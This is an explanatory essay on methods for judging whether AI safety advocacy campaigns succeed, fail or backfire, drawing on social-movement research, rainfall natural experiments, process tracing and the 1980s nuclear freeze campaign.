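# Judging whether AI safety advocacy campaigns help or backfire

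## What it means for a campaign to help or backfire

AI safety advocacy is the organised effort to get governments, companies or the public to act on severe risks from artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Advocates write open letters, lobby for bills, sponsor videos, march, and sometimes resign publicly from AI companies. Both the advocacy and the dispute about its effects have grown quickly since March 2023, when the signers of an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Supporters credit a letter or march with getting governments to take the subject seriously, while critics think the same event gave opponents of regulation a reason to organise.

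There was evidence in September 2026 both that AI safety advocacy helps and that it backfires. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over fears that its product could destroy humanity, and his announcement drew more than 170 million views on Twitter. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that weeks of serious press coverage followed, that many lawmakers began calling for regulation, and that in polling by Blue Rose Research the public's attention to AI rose more in a week than in the past year. Johnston, who writes for an AI watchdog and sides with the advocates, also reports that a wave of attacks on AI safety groups came next, many from people close to the industry and the White House, and that President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX" in a post. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, described growing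 alarm in the industry and a struggle to turn its warnings into action. A week later, in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti called the movement "extremely counterproductive".

### What advocates ask for, and from whom

The demands run from mild to drastic. Disclosure rules would make companies publish their safety plans and report accidents. Testing rules would have outside evaluators check models for dangerous abilities, and some advocates want those evaluators to work inside the companies. A pause would temporarily halt the training of more powerful systems. The London marchers pictured at the top of *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026) wanted a pause to last until legislation was in place. The most far-reaching demand is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at practically everything.

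The people making these demands include staff at nonprofits such as ControlAI, academics, political organisers, and current and former employees of AI companies. Many AI researchers share their worry. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 10% or more. A much looser group surrounds these campaigners. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes how little connects Hollywood writers striking over AI clauses, towns fighting a data centre and researchers writing reports on the singularity.

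Advocates also differ on whom to persuade. *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) distinguishes an inside game of building trust with insiders and looking for compromises from an outside game of applying public pressure and accepting a more adversarial relationship. The essay is about AI companies, but the distinction applies equally well to governments. For about a decade, the inside game received most of the money. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. Douglas adds that the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has never directly funded advocacy for a pause. The balance has begun to shift. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6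 million.

People in the field disagree about whether a popular AI safety movement would help. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argued that it would change the policy debate for the worse, and that advocates were "summoning spirits" they could not control. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace thinks that getting the public involved is not very dangerous, and that colleagues wrongly imagine the public as a "wild and crazy god". *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that advocates need to mobilise at least some of the public, but that talk of extinction will not build the movement. These are all predictions about whether a campaign would backfire, so comparing them requires a definition of "backfire".

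### Success, failure and backfire

A campaign succeeds when it brings its goal closer. It fails when things end up roughly where they would have been anyway, so the advocates lose time and money but do no harm to their cause. It backfires when it pushes its goal further away.

All three verdicts depend on the counterfactual, what would have happened without the campaign. On a scale where higher means closer to the goal, let Y₁ be the position the world reaches with the campaign and Y₀ the position it would have reached without it. The campaign's effect is Y₁ − Y₀. The campaign succeeds if the effect is positive, fails if it is about zero and backfires if it is negative. Researchers cannot observe Y₀, so they have to estimate it.

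Whether a campaign wins is therefore a poor guide to whether it helped. Suppose a campaign raises a bill's chance of passing from 10% to 30%. The campaign has helped, even though the bill will probably fail. If a campaign instead lowers a bill's chance from 90% to 70%, it has hurt the bill, but the bill will probably pass and the advocates will probably celebrate. Amenta and Young (1999), in *How Social Movements Matter*, warn against calling whatever follows a movement its "outcome". The conditions that give rise to a movement may also produce, on their own, the changes it wants. For example, a frightening new AI model could prompt both protesters and legislators to act without either group influencing the other.

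Critics make the opposite error when they treat an angry reaction as proof of backfire. When opponents organise, spend or lobby in response to a campaign, this is counter-mobilization, and its effects should be subtracted from the campaign's gains. If a campaign wins a bill thirty votes and the opposition it provokes takes ten away, the campaign has still helped by a net twenty votes. Some of the opposition may also have arisen without the campaign. Johnston found that versions of the September attacks on AI safety groups had been circulating long before Coxon resigned.

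Some campaigns really do backfire, though. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) write in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* that movements "can do worse than fail", and give repression and heavier policing as examples. Paul Burstein notes in another chapter of *How Social Movements Matter* that organisations trying to change public opinion often fail and sometimes turn the public against their positions.

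### Gamson's two measures and the collective goods criterion

The sociologist William Gamson devised the best-known way of scoring a movement's results, in a study of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998) describes Gamson's two measures, acceptance and new advantages. Acceptance means that a group's antagonists come to treat it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests. New advantages are gains for the people the group is meant to benefit, during the challenge or afterward. Gamson called the outcome a full response when a group got both, co-optation when it got only acceptance, preemption when it got only new advantages, and collapse when it got neither.

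Co-optation would occur in AI policy if safety advocates sat on every advisory panel while the companies built what they would have built anyway. Douglas has a similar worry about the inside game. Preemption would occur if a government adopted testing rules but refused to meet the people who had proposed them.

Gamson's scheme has two weaknesses for judging whether a campaign helps or backfires. Its worst outcome is collapse, so it has no category for a group that leaves its own people worse off. Gamson also judged new advantages largely by whether a group achieved its stated programme, which is a harsh test for a group that asks for a great deal and gets a useful part of it. Amenta and Young instead propose the collective goods criterion, judging a movement by the benefits that reached the people it speaks for, whether or not it got what it demanded. A collective good is an advantage or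 disadvantage that falls on a whole group, so that members who never took part cannot easily be excluded from it.

Their main example shows that the two tests can give very different results. In 1934 a doctor, Francis Townsend, began organising elderly Americans behind a plan to pay $200 a month to everyone aged sixty or over, funded by a dedicated sales tax. Recipients would have to give up work and spend each payment before the next one came. The movement peaked at about a million members in 1936. Neither Congress nor any state ever passed a Townsend Plan, so the movement failed to achieve its own programme. But in 1935 Congress passed the Social Security Act, which created both means-tested assistance and national insurance for the old. If the Townsendites helped to bring that about, they were among the most influential protesters in American history.

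The collective goods criterion identifies which benefits to look at but leaves open who caused them. The textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements* states without qualification that the movement influenced the Act. Amenta and Young are more careful and say they are not trying to establish the movement's effect.

By the collective goods criterion, a campaign can also leave its intended beneficiaries worse off. In California's 1934 election for governor, the Townsendites opposed Upton Sinclair, who was promising pensions of fifty dollars a month, because he would not endorse their plan. They helped Frank Merriam, a conservative who endorsed it knowing that this committed him to nothing. This may have cost the elderly of California money. Gamson's table would record an endorsement and no pension, but the collective goods criterion prompts a researcher to check for a loss as well.

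The collective goods test is harder to apply to AI, because it is unclear who benefits and what they have gained. Townsend claimed that his plan would help everyone, but Amenta and Young could reasonably treat the aged as the beneficiaries and count pensions in dollars. AI safety advocates speak for more or less all of humanity, and the benefit they seek is avoiding a catastrophe. Nobody can measure that directly, so judges use substitutes such as laws, company practices and the pace of development, and people can dispute whether these are good substitutes. Petti argues in Reason that the advocates' programme, if carried out, would keep AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly and deprive the public of the technology needed to defend against harmful uses. Carrying it out would be a success on a programme test, but might be a disaster on a collective goods test if Petti is right about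 the consequences. Petti's argument is a forecast, however, so it offers little evidence about what campaigns have done so far.

### The routes by which a campaign acts

The sociologist Robert Fishman disputes the common scholarly assumption that protesters win concessions mainly by causing disruption. Goldstone (2004) describes movements as part of a field in which officials, allies, opposing groups and the public all shape what happens. AI safety campaigns can affect outcomes in six main ways.

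The most obvious thing a campaign can change is public opinion, meaning how many people agree with it. It can also change salience, which is how much attention an issue gets and how heavily it weighs in people's votes. Voters can favour AI regulation for years without any politician losing a seat over it. Burstein argues that governments are likely to respond to pressure when policy lags behind what the public already wants and the campaign wants the same thing. So raising salience is a good bet for advocates whose position is already popular and a bad one for others. Burstein also finds that organisations can influence legislators most directly on issues the public cares little about, so an advocate who makes AI a headline issue may make it harder for colleagues to lobby legislators privately. Industry lobbyists lose some of that influence too, which is one reason to raise salience anyway.

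A third route is through officials' private calculations. A minister or president may come to fear the technology, or may decide that a gesture towards the protesters would cause less trouble than ignoring them. Such reasoning leaves few public traces. The nuclear freeze, the 1980s American campaign for a joint halt to nuclear weapons by the United States and the Soviet Union, is a valuable comparison largely because memoirs and archives now show some of what officials were thinking.

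Campaigns can also influence companies without going through government. In 1995 Shell planned to destroy the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea. Greenpeace called for a boycott, drivers in Germany bought their fuel elsewhere, and within weeks Shell dropped the plan. Giugni cautions that even in a case this clear, one cannot rule out in advance that a third party led Shell to change its decision. The same caution applies to the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who spoke in September 2026 of the need to "pace" development. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had already endorsed the idea in July, before Coxon resigned.

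A fifth route is through rival governments, where it is hardest to predict whether a campaign will help or backfire. Pressure that slows American developers could make it easier to agree on a mutual limit with China, or it could persuade the Chinese government that now is the time to catch up.

Finally, a campaign can backfire by prompting its opponents to organise. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* lists countermovements among movements' unintended effects, such as the growth of the pro-life movement after the legalisation of abortion. An AI example is Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), which likens AI safety experts to a "censorship industry" and singles out the demand for evaluators inside companies. Johnston tried to measure the wider reaction by collecting over 10,000 tweets and sorting them into nine lines of attack, each of which spiked just after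 Coxon's resignation. The timing is informative, but it is weaker evidence about cause, because Amodei published an essay calling for slower development in the same period, and Johnston thinks the essay probably explains the attacks on METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The tweets were also gathered by searching for hostile keywords, so they can't show how many people the hostility persuaded.

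### Why a verdict needs a goal, a time span and an audience

That September, salience rose, some lawmakers and company heads moved towards the advocates, and opponents and the White House moved against them. According to *Collective Action Outcomes* (Bosi and Uba, 2021), researchers have moved from asking whether movements succeed to tracing "gains and losses" like these, as one group did for the 2014 campaign to raise Seattle's minimum wage. Judging whether a campaign helped or backfired overall also requires saying what it was for.

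Advocates disagree about what counts as helping. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, contrasts two plans. One seeks a global pause lasting decades and benefits from mass awareness. In the other, a fallback in case the race continues, companies that take the danger seriously stay ahead, then use their lead for safety research at the last possible moment. A campaign urging worried employees to quit could serve the pause by raising awareness, but also deprive those companies of the people the fallback requires. Alexander thinks some advocates are giving up the fallback for almost no gain in the odds of a pause. Someone who considers the fallback hopeless would not count the resignations as a loss.

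Whether a campaign seems to have helped can also depend on when it is judged. Giugni and Bosi (2012), in *The Impact of Protest Movements on the Establishment*, give the example of the 1968 French student protests, which brought a higher education reform that revisions had weakened by the end of the year. Other effects take years or decades to appear. Amenta and colleagues report that protest has the most influence when an issue is first getting onto the agenda, and less once legislators are writing, passing and enforcing a law. An early assessment of a young movement will therefore tend to overstate its success.

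Whether a campaign helps or backfires also depends on whose reaction counts. A warning about extinction may convince an engineer at an AI company and do nothing for a voter worried about work, which is roughly what *From Catastrophic to Concrete* predicts. Democrats and Republicans may respond differently to the same march. If the goal is a federal law that needs the president's signature, a president who calls the danger a hoax is a serious setback, and the campaign would have to change the president's mind, win enough votes in Congress to override a veto, or wait for a successor. If the goal is to make a few companies more careful, the president's statement may hardly matter.

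## How researchers test whether a movement changed anything

After choosing a goal, a time span and an audience, an evaluator still has to estimate Y₀, the position the world would have reached without the campaign. Researchers have several methods for this, but most are better at detecting local or immediate effects than a national backlash, which is what critics of AI safety campaigns worry about most.

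### Why attribution is hard

Attribution means deciding how much of an observed change a campaign caused. The main obstacle is that something else may have caused both the protest and the policy change, as Amenta and Young warned.

Italy's retreat from nuclear power shows how hard it can be to separate a movement's effect from that of an outside event. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union. Antinuclear protest surged in Italy that year, and a referendum in 1987 led to a moratorium that ended the country's nuclear plans. Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, explain the surge in protest as a reaction to the accident. They also report that nearly all Italian parties had supported nuclear energy before the accident, and that every major party except the Christian Democrats switched sides right after it. The Christian Democrats followed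 shortly before the referendum, hoping to make it matter less. The protesters may have helped, but the accident could have produced much of the change without them.

A common cause can also work slowly. American legislators became more supportive of women's issues as the women's movement grew, but Soule and colleagues tested this link with data from 1956 to 1979 and found it to be spurious, as Suh (2012) describes in *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond*. More women were taking paid jobs, which both strengthened the movement and improved women's position.

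Public opinion is the hardest of these background causes to deal with. Burstein found that when a study detects a direct effect of protest on policy, the effect shrinks or disappears once researchers control for the public's preferences, according to Giugni's *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements* (2008). Two explanations would produce the same statistics. Politicians may have been following voters all along, making the protest irrelevant. Or the protest may have changed voters' minds and the voters then changed policy, in which case controlling for opinion removes the effect the researcher was looking for.

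Causation can also run backwards. People are more willing to join a movement that seems to be winning, and Suh cites McAdam's argument that success attracts supporters by giving them a sense of their own power. If legislators signal that they will pass a bill, more people may attend rallies for it, and the rallies will appear to have caused the vote. Timing can also hide a movement's effect. Swiss voters approved a ten-year nuclear moratorium in 1990, when the country's antinuclear movement was already exhausted. Giugni and Yamasaki think the conflict had by then moved from occupied building sites into hearings, parliament and referendums. A researcher who looked only at protest just before the vote would find little of it, and might miss the effects of years of earlier protest.

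Careful researchers can reach different conclusions from the same data. Gamson concluded from the protest groups he studied that radical tactics and centralised organisation were associated with success. Goldstone reanalysed the data in 1980 and found that neither mattered, and that groups tended to succeed during broad national crises. Several later reanalyses mostly supported Gamson.

### Natural experiments

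If a lottery decided which towns held a large protest, other causes of change would even out between the towns with and without one. Researchers can't run such a lottery on past protests, but the weather sometimes has a similar effect. They call this kind of accident a natural experiment, and they call it an instrumental variable when they use it to isolate the part of a cause that varies by chance.

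The best-known application to protest concerns the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that took off with rallies on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing income tax. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) estimated that between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended nationwide. They compared 588 counties that got at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 counties that stayed dry, adjusting for how often it rains in each county in April. The wet and dry counties had voted similarly in 2006 and 2008. Rain roughly halved attendance at the rallies.

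By 2010 the dry counties had about 13% more local Tea Party organisers, relative to the average, and their rallies that April were about twice as large. Strong support for the movement was about 6 percentage points higher in dry districts, against an average of 12%. The Republican share of the vote in the November 2010 House elections was 1.55 percentage points higher in dry counties. Sitting members of Congress from dry districts cast about one more conservative vote out of the 24 that the American Conservative Union scored in 2010, and Democrats there were more likely to retire.

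Madestam and colleagues scaled these differences by crowd size and estimated about twelve additional Republican votes for each additional protester. Their rough national total of 3.2 to 5.8 million votes works out to closer to seven per protester. Both ratios are surprisingly high. The researchers attribute them to recruitment, saying that strangers met at the rallies, formed local groups and kept working until the election. They also say that the national total would be much smaller at the low end of their margin of error.

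The scaling relies on a strong assumption, which economists call the exclusion restriction, that rain affected later politics only by keeping people away from the rallies. Madestam and colleagues concede that a wet rally may also be less inspiring for those who attend, and that bad weather may keep reporters at home. Local newspapers in rainy areas carried about one fewer Tea Party article that week, a drop of 20–25%. If these other routes matter, the study still shows that good rallies helped the movement, but it no longer shows how much effect each extra protester had.

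Studies that use rain as a stand-in for protest assume that rain affects the outcome only through protest. In *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, Mellon (2025) reviewed 289 studies and listed 194 ways in which weather might break this kind of assumption. Other researchers use rain as a stand-in for quite different things, and if they are right that rain changes those things, each is a potential way for rain to affect the outcome without going through protest. The same problem applies to their own studies. Mellon concludes that this is strong initial evidence against all studies of this type, and that side effects of a plausible size are often large enough to overturn published results.

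A separate problem is that neighbouring counties get the same weather. *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, calls the Tea Party study a serious analysis but suggests that it has closer to 5 or 10 independent observations than 2,758. The 2015 working paper *Spurious Weather Effects* shows that when rainfall and the outcome both follow regional patterns, standard tests can report an effect that does not exist in up to 99% of cases.

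To test whether regional patterns alone could explain their result, Madestam and colleagues reran their analysis using rainfall from other days between 1980 and 2008, when there were no rallies. Storms on those days also covered whole regions, so if regional patterns were responsible, some of those dates should have matched the original result. None gave a combined effect as large. This makes a geographic coincidence less likely, but it cannot show that rain affected the outcome by changing the size of the crowd.

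Comparing wet and dry counties also cannot detect an effect that was the same everywhere, and no further checks would fix this. If television pictures of the rallies had angered Democrats equally in every county, the study would have missed it. A rainfall study of AI safety marches would have the same limit. A hostile post by the president would reach wet and dry places alike, so the study could find a positive local effect even if the movement was losing ground nationally.

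#### Civil rights protest and the 1968 election

Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, used rain to study a case where a common cause was a severe problem. The assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968 set off 137 violent protests and might also have directly changed how people voted that November. But the news reached every county, while only some had heavy rain in the following week, when about 95% of the violence took place. Because rain discourages protest, Wasow could use it to estimate the effect of the violence separately. In counties that were at least 90% white, he estimated that violent protest nearby lowered the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 5.6 to 7.9 points. As a check, he repeated the analysis with rain from before the assassination and from 11 to 30 April, when there was little unrest. Neither had a detectable relationship with the vote.

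Ordinary regressions, which compare counties near the violence with similar counties further away, gave a much smaller drop of 1.6 to 1.8 points. These regressions may understate the effect, or rain may have deterred an unusual set of protests or affected voting in some other way. It is hard to tell which, so the larger estimates based on rainfall deserve some suspicion. Wasow's most striking claim does not rely on them. He simulated the election 10,000 times without the violence, shifting an average of 1.96 points from Richard Nixon to Hubert Humphrey in the affected counties, and Humphrey won about 75% of the time.

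Wasow found that nonviolent protests had the opposite effect. Counties within 100 miles of such protests in the two years before an election gave Democratic presidential candidates 1.6–2.5% more of the vote. He could not use rainfall for this estimate, so he compared similar counties over the 1964, 1968 and 1972 elections. Unmeasured differences between counties are therefore a bigger worry.

The political scientist Ryan Enos, quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, urges caution about applying the 1960s findings to the present, because racial politics have changed and the destruction then was far greater. AI safety campaigns differ from the 1960s civil rights protests even more than today's protests over race do. Wasow's study still suggests that tactics can determine whether a protest helps or backfires, and researchers have also tested this possibility in experiments on confrontational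 protest.

### Comparisons over time and across countries

When researchers can't rely on a chance event such as rain, they can compare opinion and policy before and after a protest, or between places with a lot of protest and places with little. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) did both for 14 protest movements between 2017 and 2022, on causes including gun control, immigration, the environment and gender equality. It tracked them with Twitter data, Google searches, frequent surveys and election results. The protests produced a lot of online activity but almost no change in political attitudes or votes, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects. The exception was the wave of protest after the killing of George Floyd in 2020, which shifted views on racial discrimination and won votes for the Democrats.

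This is probably the best available guide to how a typical modern American protest affects public opinion, and it is discouraging for anyone planning a march. It is harder to reconcile with the Tea Party findings. One possible explanation is that the Tea Party rallies founded a movement, and the organisers they recruited worked for another year and a half. A before-and-after comparison is better at detecting a sudden jump in opinion than slow growth like this.

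The order of events gives researchers a little more evidence. Using some 275,000 headlines and 400,000 pages of the Congressional Record, Wasow tested whether the amount of protest on one day helped predict the next day's front pages and speeches in Congress. Nonviolent protest helped predict talk of civil rights, and violent protest helped predict talk of riots. When he swapped the pairings, 17 of 18 tests found no predictive link, which is difficult to explain if a general mood of unrest was driving the protests, headlines and speeches alike. However, headlines and speeches also helped predict other trends, so protesters were not the only people setting the agenda. Prediction doesn't prove cause either, since a protest that organisers time to coincide with a debate in Congress will also predict the speeches.

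#### Giugni's three movements

Marco Giugni made the most systematic comparison across countries, using yearly figures from 1975 to 1995 on the ecology, antinuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland. He compared three accounts of how protest changes policy. In the direct-effect model, a movement succeeds by its own strength. In the indirect-effect model, it first wins over the public or political parties, who then change policy. In the joint-effect model, protest works only if it is strong while the movement already has allies in power, a favourable public, or both.

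The joint-effect model did best, and the indirect model did badly. Protest was most likely to precede a change in policy when the movement had both allies and public opinion on its side. The ecology movement had the most influence, the antinuclear movement had less, and the peace movement had none that Giugni could detect. His explanation is that some demands threaten the state's core interests more than others, and military policy is close to that core.

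Giugni and Yamasaki later checked these results by a different method, qualitative comparative analysis. For each of 30 periods of unusually high or low protest, they recorded, yes or no, whether protest was high, whether public opinion was favourable, whether sympathetic parties held many seats, and whether policy changed within two years (five for nuclear energy). Then they looked for combinations of the first three that went with a change in policy. They concluded that protest alone never changed policy.

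That conclusion depends on where Giugni and Yamasaki set their cutoffs. When comparing movements, they counted public opinion on the environment as favourable only at about 63% or higher. Opinion fell short of that in the United States in 1987–90 (58%) and Switzerland in 1985–86 (54%). Both had high protest and weak allies, and policy still changed, so they look like cases of protest succeeding alone. When comparing countries, the researchers set the cutoff at 48% for the United States and 53% for Switzerland, which turned the same two periods into cases of protest plus a favourable public. They acknowledge that small changes in measurement can alter the results of this method. The joint-effect model also fit the United States best in Giugni's original analysis but Italy best in the later one, partly because the researchers had by then found missing Italian opinion data.

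The ranking of the three movements stayed the same when the method changed, and I would put more weight on it than on the rule about protest alone. The ranking is discouraging for AI safety advocates, because the more governments treat AI as a source of military and economic power, the more AI policy will resemble the area where Giugni found that movements had the least influence.

The ranking can miss delayed effects, though. American peace protest peaked in 1981–83, during the nuclear freeze campaign, and those years are coded as protest with no change in policy. The two-year window excludes the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. To learn how the protests affected officials' thinking, researchers have to read the officials' papers, because a yes-or-no entry can't show it.

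### Process tracing

Process tracing means testing a causal claim about a single case by checking for the evidence that each step would have left. If a campaign led a minister to drop a plan, she must have known about the campaign before she made the decision. She probably discussed it with someone, and one of them may have written the conversation down.

Some of this evidence matters mainly when it is missing. If the minister dropped the plan a month before the campaign began, the campaign can't have caused her decision. If she knew about the campaign before she decided, it may have, but this adds only a little support, because ministers ignore plenty of campaigns they know about. Political scientists call this a hoop test, which a claim must pass to remain plausible.

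In a smoking-gun test, researchers look for evidence that matters mainly if they find it. A private note in which the minister tells a colleague that she is giving way because of the marches would come close to proving the claim. Its absence would prove little, because people often don't write such things down.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far a piece of evidence should move someone. All the numbers here are invented. Say that a researcher starts out thinking there is a 0.3 chance that the campaign mattered. She reckons that a search of the minister's files would turn up a private memo crediting the campaign with probability 0.6 if the campaign did matter, and 0.1 if it did not. The second number is above zero because the minister might have blamed the marchers for a decision she had really made on grounds of cost. If the researcher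 finds the memo, her new probability is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72.

In 1,000 hypothetical cases of this kind, the campaign mattered in 300, and a search finds a memo in 180 of those. A search also finds a memo in 70 of the 700 cases where the campaign did not matter. So the campaign mattered in 180 of the 250 cases where a search finds a memo, or 72%.

Now suppose she searches and finds nothing. That happens in 120 of the 300 cases where the campaign mattered and in 630 of the 700 where it did not, so the probability that it mattered falls to 120/750, or 0.16. Missing evidence counts more against a claim when we would expect to find that evidence if the claim were true. The table adds two more invented cases, each starting from 0.3.

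| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the campaign mattered | Chance of finding it if it did not | Probability after finding it | Probability after searching in vain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private memo, files open | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Private memo, most files still secret | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Proof that the minister knew of the campaign in time | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

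The row for secret files applies to most recent campaigns. A leaked memo is as informative as one from an open archive, but failing to find one barely changes the probability. Critics who point out that no official has admitted to being swayed by AI safety advocates are therefore relying on weak evidence, though it would be much stronger in forty years. The bottom row is a hoop test, in which passing raises the probability modestly and failing nearly rules out the hypothesis.

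The arithmetic can hide weaknesses in the method. The probabilities, including the starting one, are judgements. Given the same memo from the open files, a sceptic who began at 0.1 would end at 0.4, while someone who began at 0.5 would end at 0.86. Evidence can also be less independent than it looks. Three officials who tell the same story in their memoirs may have read one another's books, and a researcher who treats them as three separate witnesses will be far too confident. Officials also have reasons to misstate what influenced them. A president may not want to admit to yielding to protesters, and a retired adviser may like to claim to have listened to them.

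Claims that a movement backfired have to pass the same tests. The opponents' private papers, or the timing of their decisions, should show that they did something they would not have done without the movement.

### Judging a campaign while it is still running

All these methods work best long after the event. Bosi, Giugni and Uba (2016) note in *The Consequences of Social Movements* that researchers can study a protest as it happens, but must wait for change to occur before studying its causes. They attribute the surge in research on outcomes in the late 1990s partly to the time that had passed since the protests of the 1960s. People who fund or run AI safety campaigns need to know much sooner whether they are making things worse.

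Researchers also learn little from whether a single bill passes. Suppose again that a campaign might raise a bill's chances from 10% to 30%, and that an observer thinks it equally likely that the campaign does this or does nothing. The observer's confidence that the campaign raised the bill's chances should rise from 50% to 75% if the bill passes, and fall only to 44% if it fails.

In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt explain why advocacy is hard to evaluate. A charity that hands out vaccines can repeat what worked last year, but advocates face opponents who learn, so a tactic that won one fight may lose the next. Many groups push on the same issue, which makes it hard to divide the credit, and a sudden win can follow years of apparent failure. Teles and Schmitt therefore advise funders to judge the advocates more than the individual campaign,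 by looking at whether they understand the politics, adapt when circumstances change, and have the trust of the people they need to influence. This seems sensible, but it relies heavily on the funder's judgement, and a well-connected group can skilfully pursue a strategy that backfires.

Researchers can measure some effects early, most simply with a message test. They show one randomly chosen group a video or argument, show another group something unrelated, and ask both the same questions. Because chance decides who sees what, any difference beyond random noise comes from the message. Detecting a shift from 50% to 52% support with the usual statistical standards takes about 9,800 people in each group, which is more than people tend to expect. A poll of 1,000 people split in half can reliably detect only shifts of about nine points or more, so a small test may miss harm that the message caused.

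A message test also leaves out most of what happens in politics. Respondents watch the video because they were asked to, and no opponent replies. Any change in opinion may fade within weeks. A message that does well with voters of both parties may do badly once a party leader opposes it. Researchers study this in experiments on elite cues.

A staggered roll-out gets closer to real conditions. Suppose a group plans to run advertisements and organise constituents in 40 congressional districts. It could start in 20 chosen at random and begin in the other 20 three months later. In the meantime it would compare the two sets on calls to congressional offices, local polling and the number of members who sign on to a bill. This works like the Tea Party comparison, but with a lottery in place of the rain, so the group need not worry that whatever decided which districts went first also affected the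 results in some other way. News of the campaign could still spread to districts where it hasn't started, and 40 districts is a small sample. As in the rainfall studies, the comparison would also miss any reaction the campaign provokes from the White House or a national industry group, because that would affect all 40 districts at once.

It helps if campaigners write down, before they start, which outcomes they will look at and when. Otherwise it is too easy to find a good sign somewhere. A group that checks 20 unrelated measures of a campaign with no effect has about a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. The list should include measures of harm, such as how much opposing groups spend, how many legislators come out against the bill, and whether support among Republicans and Democrats is moving apart. It should also include a forecast of how each measure would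 have moved without the campaign, since opposition to AI regulation was growing anyway. It also helps if campaigners write down what result would persuade them to stop, because otherwise they can explain away almost any reaction.

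## The nuclear freeze and the Reagan administration

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze suits process tracing well because historians have both White House papers from the time and later recollections from President Ronald Reagan's officials. The two need to be weighed separately, because what an official told colleagues in a 1982 memo may differ from what the same official remembered, or preferred to remember, in a 1999 interview, after the Cold War had ended peacefully.

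The officials may also have been responding to protesters in Europe rather than to the American freeze campaign. While Americans campaigned for a freeze, large crowds in Western Europe were demonstrating against U.S. plans to station cruise and Pershing II missiles there, starting in late 1983, to counter the Soviet Union's new SS-20s. A concession meant for German protesters is poor evidence that the American campaign worked.

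### A popular campaign that lost

In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, and several peace groups published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". They asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, each on condition that the other stopped too. Some of these groups had already been asking the United States to stop on its own. The historian Lawrence Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Forsberg had told them most Americans would agree with them if they made the demand of both countries.

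The freeze had broad public support. In November 1980, voters in 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts approved a freeze. Henry Maar reports in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that Reagan won 33 communities in the area on the same day, and that 30 of those also backed the freeze. By March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings had endorsed it. On 12 June 1982, an estimated 750,000 to one million people filled Central Park in New York for what was then the largest political rally in American history. That autumn, freeze proposals went before about a third of the American electorate and passed in nine of the ten states that voted, all but Arizona. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72% of Americans supported a freeze and 20% opposed it, almost the same as the year before.

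Many of these supporters did not hold the view very firmly. Newsweek found in March 1982 that 60% of Americans favoured a freeze but 43% had never heard of the campaign for one. In California, Reagan's home state, the proposal passed by only 52% to 48%, even though supporters spent about $2 million on advertising.

The campaign did worse in Washington. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed one in May 1983. By then its sponsors had made it non-binding and left the American and Soviet governments to decide "when and how" to freeze. Maar notes that a week after the House passed it, Congress authorised money for the MX, a new land-based missile with ten warheads. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected the resolution that autumn. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform but lost to Reagan in a landslide. His negotiators never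 discussed a freeze with the Soviet Union. In 1987 the campaign merged with another peace group.

The freeze campaign failed Gamson's test of whether a group achieved its stated programme. If it helped, it did so by bringing about changes it had not asked for, or had asked for only in part.

### The White House counter-campaign

The administration noticed the freeze. The Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze* (2021), a guide to its holdings, lists files on it from the offices for intergovernmental affairs, legislative affairs, media relations, policy development and public affairs. Maar and Jon Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, both used papers from this library.

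The administration's alarm is clearest in April 1982. On 16 April Red Cavaney, of the White House Office of Public Liaison, warned the deputy chief of staff that the freeze would probably crowd out every public issue except jobs. He advised against deriding its supporters and doubted that the White House could neutralise them completely. On 22 April William Clark, the national security adviser, asked Reagan's three closest aides for a coordinated publicity strategy. Clark wrote that month that the freeze might be "the most important national security opportunity and challenge" the administration faced. In late May David Gergen, the communications director, reported the creation of an "anti-freeze" group, which he chaired with Clark's deputy, Robert McFarlane.

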